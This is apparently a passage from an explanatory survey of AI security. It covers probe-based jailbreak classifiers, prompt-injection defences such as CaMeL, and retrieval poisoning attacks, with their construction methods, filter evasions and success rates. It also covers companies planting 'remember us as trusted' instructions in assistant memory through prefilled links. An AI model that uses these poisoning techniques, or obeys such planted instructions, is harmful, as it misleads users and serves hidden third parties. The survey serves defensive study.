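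Training a probe to work during a reply takes some care. Two replies may begin with the same harmless sentence before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one case and harmless in the other, pushing the probe's estimate towards 50 per cent. The researchers therefore give each position t a weight of

exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

where z̄ is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe then learns mostly from the passages it finds most suspicious, and averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a reply.

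If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, the system combines two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

With an invented cut-off of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would give a combined score of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the reply would continue. The combination did better than either part alone or two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

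The table compares the versions. A serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
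| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the earlier system added around 24 per cent to the cost of running a chatbot, as in the 2025 study, the final one would add less than 1 per cent. The final system also refuses only 0.05 per cent of queries. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 study, but their own figure for the earlier classifiers is 0.073 per cent, which makes the improvement much smaller.

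The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. The rewards and questions had also changed. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though only with substantial effort and automated tools.

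Anthropic and OpenAI both combine safeguards in their current products. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes two configurations of one model, with extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity in the version for general use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from the same month, describes trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of abuse. Astra itself refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

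If a classifier stopped 95 per cent of the remaining 8.5 per cent, only about 0.4 per cent of the attacks would succeed. This assumes that the classifier catches attacks that get past the model as often as it catches others. It would add much less protection if the same disguise worked against both.

### Separating the plan from untrusted text

The other approach is to assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what happens next. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. It divides the work between two language models. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a privileged model handles only trusted instructions and a quarantined model handles untrusted data, while a program called an interpreter enforces the rules.

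Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the latest invoice from their builder. A system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount, pay the builder.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the invoice, it has the quarantined model read the text and return an amount. That model cannot send money or use any other tool.
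3. The interpreter labels the amount as coming from the invoice.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks its rules. One might allow payments only to accounts that the user has saved, and require the user's approval if the amount came from an outsider.

If the invoice contains an order to forward the user's email, the quarantined model may treat it as a genuine instruction, but it cannot carry it out, and the plan contains no such step. Separating the plan from the data prevents the invoice from adding new actions, but the invoice can still supply a false amount. The labels and rules have to stop wrong values like this from reaching permitted actions.

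These protections can make an assistant less useful. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on banking tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of assistants under attack. The checks may block legitimate actions, and an assistant can't plan some tasks before reading the data. If the user says "do whatever my manager's email asks", the instructions it needs are in the untrusted text.

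Garby and Gordon designed a programming language in which every value carries a label showing where it came from. They proved noninterference, which roughly means that changing untrusted input cannot change anything meant to depend only on trusted input. Their assistant did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without its policy checks, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that the loss of utility can be avoided, although banking covers only a small part of what people ask assistants to do.

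*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also describes Task Shield, a less strict system that checks each action against the user's goal without separating the models. On AgentDojo, it had an attack success rate of 2.07 per cent and a utility of 69.79 per cent. It offers no guarantee, since its checks also depend on judgement about language. Microsoft has developed a stricter system, FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as using fixed rules about how information flows to block indirect injections.

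### Whether the problem can be solved

Within days of the remote-work bot's hijacking, a dispute began over whether prompt injection could be fixed. Software developers were used to fixing injection attacks by correcting the syntax of a command, but one of them, quoted by Gizmodo, said this couldn't work for language models because they have no formal syntax to correct. More than three years later, David C similarly concluded for the NCSC that it is "very possible" nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

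He proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing privileges that they themselves lack. He argues that developers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but that a model will always be confusable to some extent, so they should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. He worries about a repeat of the early 2010s, when many websites had come to depend on SQL before their owners had protected it.

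*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), cited in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), found that many published defences failed against adaptive attackers.

Later results for individual models are more encouraging. In May 2026 attackers hijacked a browser assistant running on Opus 4.8 in 31.5 per cent of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent. The scenarios also can't include attacks invented later, and on the other test Opus 5 still failed 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts.

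People who favour safe system design mostly accept that models will remain possible to trick, but think secure products can be built anyway. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, proposes that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose assistants built on current models can reliably guarantee security, so they recommend building assistants for narrower jobs.

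David C agrees with much of this and cites both their work and CaMeL. He wants fixed safeguards outside the model, and he repeats a rule from an online discussion involving Willison that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. It could safely read the email and draft a summary, but it would lose access to the user's other messages until it had discarded the stranger's text.

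The disagreement is therefore about how much usefulness developers must give up. A product that only summarises text can lose little usefulness under strict limits, but one meant to manage a person's inbox, calendar and bank account is much less appealing if it has to ask permission for everything. Training and classifiers restrict a product less but can still fail, and the acceptable failure rate depends on what the product can do. A rate of one in 1,000 may be tolerable if the result is a wrong summary, but not if it is an unauthorised bank transfer.

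David C also recommends logging what the model reads and does, since attackers usually have to refine their attempts. If an attack works only once in 500 tries, most attackers will fail many times first, and an operator who looks for these failures may be able to block the account before an attempt succeeds. Attackers who can practise on their own copy of the product won't leave these failures in the operator's logs. He advises organisations that can't tolerate the remaining risk to consider whether to use a language model for the job at all.

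## Planted documents in chatbots' search indexes and memories, 2023 onwards

An attacker can mislead a chatbot by planting a page that states something false. A chatbot that looks up the page may repeat the claim, and a filter that searches for hidden instructions will not flag the page because it contains none. Since 2023 researchers have measured how few such pages an attacker needs. Some companies have also tried to plant notes praising themselves in the memories that chatbots keep about users.

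### How a chatbot fetches documents

To set up retrieval-augmented generation, a developer cuts the stored documents into short passages. A model called a retriever turns each passage into a vector, and the software saves these vectors in an index. When a user asks a question, the system works like this:

1. The retriever turns the question into a vector.
2. The software compares that vector with the vectors in the index, by cosine similarity or dot product.
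3. It takes the nearest few passages, often five or ten, and puts them in the prompt with the question.
4. The language model writes an answer based on them.

A planted passage can take effect as soon as the software has indexed it.

### Near the question, and wrong

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two conditions that a planted passage must meet. Under the retrieval condition, the passage's vector must lie close enough to the question's vector for the software to fetch the passage. Under the generation condition, its text must lead the language model to give the false answer. A copy of the question easily meets the first condition but contains no answer, while a well-written false paragraph may meet the second but lie further from the question than genuine passages do.

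The researchers had GPT-4 write a false passage of about 30 words, checked that it made a language model give the false answer, and put the question in front of it. For "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", for example, the passage described Tim Cook leaving Apple to take the job. The attacker needed no access to the retriever, the stored texts or the chatbot's language model, but had to know the question.

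The table shows why both parts are necessary. In each case, the researchers planted five texts per question in a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and the software fetched five passages to answer each question.

| What the attacker planted | Share of fetched passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
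| An order to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question, then the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The combined attack also succeeded on 99 per cent of questions with a collection of 5.2 million passages and 91 per cent with one of 8.8 million. These figures are for Google's PaLM 2, tested on 100 questions per collection, and seven other language models were about as vulnerable. A larger collection gave little protection, probably because a planted passage competes only with the passages nearest the same question, however many others there are. Larger training sets likewise gave little protection against Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

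However, the test favoured the attacker, because the software fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the language model often received only planted text. When the software fetched 50 passages, of which at most a tenth were planted, the attack still succeeded for 41 per cent of questions on the collection of 5.2 million. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than existing attacks.

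Zou and colleagues also built a chatbot on a full copy of English Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words, and the attack succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of questions. The success rate was lower, at 52 to 72 per cent, against an agent that could search several times before answering. Ordinary testing would probably miss the planted texts. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the software fetched a planted text for 0.3 per cent of them, and none of the answers changed.

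### Passages that match many questions

An attacker who doesn't know what people will ask needs a passage that lies near many questions at once. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found that such passages exist. Their program starts with an ordinary passage and replaces its tokens one at a time to increase

(1/n) × Σ q · p = q̄ · p

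where p is the passage's vector, the sum runs over the vectors q of n sample questions, and q̄ is their average. The two sides are equal because the average of the dot products is the dot product with the average. The attacker can therefore ignore the separate questions and aim at one point, the middle of the group. To plant several passages, the program first sorts the questions into groups of similar ones and writes a passage for the middle of each.

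The researchers tested the passages on new questions and counted an attack as successful if at least one planted passage was among the 20 nearest. The table gives the results for the same Wikipedia questions and a similar collection of 2.6 million passages.

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 planted passages | 50 planted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever with extra training on search questions | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
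| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, the success rate was at least 50 per cent for every retriever in the table. Passages written for one subject also worked on others. Fifty passages that the researchers had optimised on general Wikipedia questions came up for 94 per cent of questions in a finance collection.

This attack requires much more knowledge than Zou and colleagues' does, because the program needs the retriever's weights. Passages made for one retriever succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on a similar one and never on a different type. They also had no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search method that doesn't use learned vectors.

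Once a passage is fetched, it must also convey the attacker's message. The optimised passages are mostly gibberish, and when Zou and colleagues planted some, they made up 99 per cent of the passages fetched, but the chatbot gave the false answer only 1 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues tried starting each passage with a fixed sentence about a government conspiracy and optimising only the rest. Ten such passages came up for 59.6 per cent of questions with Contriever, the weakest retriever, so a user would probably see the message within two or three searches.

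### Why one vector can be near so many questions

One reason is that the dot product grows with vector length. Suppose two questions have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has a genuine passage with the same vector as the question. Each genuine passage scores 1 on its own question. A planted passage at (3, 3) scores 3 on both and ranks first, although it points 45 degrees away from each. Cosine similarity ignores length, so under that measure the planted passage scores only 0.71 on each question, compared with 1 for the genuine passage.

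A planted passage can still rank first for every question under cosine similarity if the questions' vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Suppose two questions have vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their genuine passages are at (10, 3) and (10, −3). Each genuine passage has a similarity of 0.98 to its question. A planted passage at (10, 0) has a similarity of 0.995 to both questions, so it ranks first for both.

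Researchers call a vector that lies near unusually many others a hub, and a space whose vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions anisotropic. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) compared nine retrievers and found both effects. Retrievers that use the dot product tended to be easier to attack, and the successful passages had unusually long vectors. Among retrievers that use cosine similarity, the attack worked better on E5, which gives even random pairs of texts a high similarity, than on MiniLM, which spreads texts out more evenly. With so few models, this is only a correlation, and the paper leaves the question of cause to later work.

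Contriever, a retriever that many earlier studies had attacked, was exceptionally vulnerable. A single planted passage could reach the top ten for every question on a subject. Results for Contriever alone are therefore weak evidence about other retrievers.

### Targeting one subject

Most people who want to manipulate search results care about a particular subject, such as a politician or a product. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore gave the attacker half of the known questions about a subject and tested the planted passages on the other half. Each passage began with the attacker's message, followed by 100 optimised tokens. The attacker knew the retriever's weights but could not read the collection.

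With six of the nine retrievers, ten planted passages among 8.8 million were enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on a subject, averaged over eight subjects. If the attacker knew the exact question, a single passage ranked first every time with all nine retrievers. Targeting questions on every possible subject was much harder, and with most retrievers 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 per cent of them.

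In another test the researchers invented a phone brand and gave it an absurd advertisement praising it for deleting important photos. They planted the advertisement in a collection where about 115,000 passages mentioned the iPhone or related terms. Ten plain copies never appeared in the top ten results for questions about buying a phone, but ten optimised versions appeared there for 76 per cent of the questions, about as often as the iPhone did.

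### Whether real search engines are harder to fool

A reasonable objection to all these experiments is that the researchers put the texts straight into the index. A commercial search engine has to find a page before ranking it, and the ranking depends on much more than vector similarity, including signs of whether other people trust the site. Its operator also keeps the retriever's weights secret, which is a serious obstacle to Zhong and colleagues' attack.

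Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, accept part of this objection. They argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a trusted search engine, so they concentrate on the case where one result in ten is bad. But when they added a single false passage to ten results from Google, a small language model called Mistral gave the attacker's answer to 80 per cent of questions about recent news. The experiment did not test how easily an attacker could get a false page into the search results.

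The evidence from live products is much weaker, but it shows that bad pages do affect answers. Google's AI-written search summaries once recommended putting glue on pizza, which Xiang and colleagues blame on unreliable web pages. In both audits of the Pravda network, commercial chatbots repeated false claims far less often than in Zou and colleagues' tests, where the rate was 90 per cent or more, though nobody had planted a page to match each question for the audits.

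The objection has less force for the many chatbots that search a private collection. Their developers often use a retriever whose weights are free to download, and the files may have no public reputation to rank them by. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested such an attack on OpenWebUI, a popular program for running a chatbot on one's own files. Using its standard settings, they loaded the seven Harry Potter books and added ten hostile passages about Harry that they had optimised earlier on different data. The software fetched at least one of these passages for 65 per cent of 20 new questions, and 35 per cent of the answers turned negative about him. The same hostile message without the optimised text was fetched for 5 per cent of questions and turned no answers negative.

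OpenWebUI is real software, but the researchers tested their own copy with only seven books in it, so the result applies fairly directly to a small company's document chatbot and only loosely to a web search engine.

### Restricting sources and looking for odd vectors

The most direct defence is to control who can add to the collection. If a hospital's chatbot searches only guidelines that its own staff have approved, a stranger can't plant a passage by publishing a web page. An employee still could, as Zou and colleagues point out. Restricting the chatbot to well-known sites helps less if the public can write on them, as with Wikipedia or Reddit. The chatbot also loses whatever useful information the excluded sources contain.

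A developer who needs open sources can try to detect planted passages. The very long vectors that succeed under the dot product are easy to spot, so Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter that discards any passage whose vector is longer than that of every legitimate passage. The filter caught their attack, so they changed the attack to penalise long vectors. Its passages then still reached the top ten for 9.6 per cent of questions after filtering, compared with almost none for earlier attacks. The filter is worth having because evading it made the attack less successful, but it can't help a retriever that uses cosine similarity.

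Perplexity filtering also caught the optimised gibberish until the researchers shortened it or made it more fluent, and these adapted versions kept most of their success. Zou and colleagues' passages needed no adaptation because GPT-4 had written them in normal prose. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted passage was worded differently.

One defence rewords the user's question before the search, to move it away from a planted passage that copies the original wording. In Zou and colleagues' tests, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 97 to 87 per cent, 99 to 93 per cent and 91 to 79 per cent on the three collections. A good retriever gives a paraphrase a vector similar to the original's. *RevPRAG* (2024) tries to detect the attack later, from the language model's internal activity as it answers.

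### Asking each document separately

Xiang and colleagues assume that some planted passages will get through and limit what each can do. Their system, RobustRAG, is similar to the partition voting that Levine and Feizi proposed for training data, but it needs only one model. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Give the language model the question with one document at a time, and tell it to answer "I don't know" if the document doesn't help.
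2. Ignore the "I don't know" replies.
3. Return the answer that most of the remaining replies give.

A planted document can't affect the model's output for the other documents, so it controls only one vote. Suppose the software fetches ten documents, and two are planted to support the same false answer. The result then depends on how many of the other eight contain the right answer.

| Honest documents with the right answer | Honest documents that are silent | Vote, right to false | Result |
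|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 7 to 2 | Right |
| 3 | 5 | 3 to 2 | Right |
| 2 | 6 | 2 to 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 7 | 1 to 2 | False |

In the last row, the attacker still wins even though 80 per cent of the documents are honest, because the result depends on how many honest documents answer the question. Very few may do so on an obscure subject, one of Alyukov and colleagues' data voids. Voting is therefore least reliable where planted pages are most likely to reach a chatbot.

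An attacker can also exploit disagreement among the honest documents. If five of the eight honest documents give the current answer and three give an outdated one, two planted documents that support the outdated answer tie the vote at five to five. The leading answer is certain to win only if its lead among the honest documents is larger than the number of planted ones.

Counting votes is harder when the model writes freely, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG takes the keywords from each reply, counts each keyword once per reply, and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. By default, a keyword must appear in a fifth of the replies or in three replies, whichever is fewer. With ten replies the threshold is two, so two planted documents with the same wrong answer can get its keyword included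 beside the correct one, and the model then has to choose between them.

Another version adds up the model's predictions for each next token. Each document yields a probability between 0 and 1 for every possible token, so one planted document can raise a token's total by at most 1.

Most of the tests used one planted document among ten. On the questions about recent news, the keyword version cut the success rate of false passages against Mistral from 80 to 15 per cent, and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 16 to 72 per cent. It worked equally well against hidden instructions, because the model processes each document separately and an instruction in one can't affect how it processes another. Without an attack, it answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary system.

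For 38 per cent of these questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the planted document contained. That figure is lower than the 72 per cent because it covers every possible attack, including one designed to beat RobustRAG. For multiple-choice questions, where simple voting works, they could prove it for about 70 per cent. The proven share falls to zero when five of the ten documents are planted.

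The defence made answers take 1.2 to 3.7 times as long to generate. It also works better for short factual answers than for long ones. When Mistral wrote biographies, its quality score fell from 78 to 65 with the keyword version and to 71 with the better of the two token-based settings. The defence also has trouble with questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, since no single document can answer them. The researchers suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones.

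### Companies that plant recommendations in memory

If an assistant adds its saved notes to every conversation, a note planted in its memory reaches the model whatever the user asks, while a planted web page has to be among the closest matches to the question out of millions of passages. But the planted note affects only one user.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to exploit this. Some websites and emails contain a button that offers to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompt contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button.

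Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were all real businesses rather than criminals. They worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons were marketed as a way to get cited by chatbots.

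These figures count attempts. Microsoft gives no success rate and doesn't say how many people clicked. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report is good evidence that companies want to influence chatbots in this way, but it doesn't show how many recommendations they have changed.

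The method also gets round a common defence, which is to train models to give more weight to the user than to a web page, because the link fills in the company's words as the user's own message. Marking text from outside sources won't help unless the software also marks requests filled in by a link. Microsoft lists two other routes into memory: hidden instructions in documents that the assistant reads, and prompts that people copy from elsewhere and paste in.

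MITRE's ATLAS catalogue now lists memory poisoning under persistence, where it also put Tay. The label fits memory poisoning better, because a saved note remains after the conversation ends. The note can also cause the assistant to favour more material than the company intended. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comment sections or forums, so an assistant with a saved note to trust the whole site may give extra weight to strangers' posts there.

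### Letting users see what the assistant remembers

A planted note is much easier to remove than a backdoor, because it is a sentence in a list rather than a change to billions of weights. Copilot users can read their saved memories, delete them individually or switch the feature off. Microsoft also filters prompts for known injection patterns. It recommends that people check where an AI link leads before clicking it, and that they clear the memory from time to time.

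These controls depend on users suspecting something. Microsoft says that people may not realise somebody has manipulated their assistant, and wouldn't know how to check or fix it if they did. A note that calls a health website reliable also looks like something the user might have saved on purpose.

Microsoft has published searches that companies can run on their email and chat messages to find links that open an assistant with a prewritten request containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". These searches should find the buttons that people use now, but like any blocklist, they can miss links that are worded differently and flag harmless ones.

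A better time to check would be before anything is saved, when the software could ask the user. The user would have only a few notes to read, unlike Mitsuku's supervisor, who had to check what a chatbot learned from the public. The notes would be easier to judge if the software also showed which link or document each one came from.
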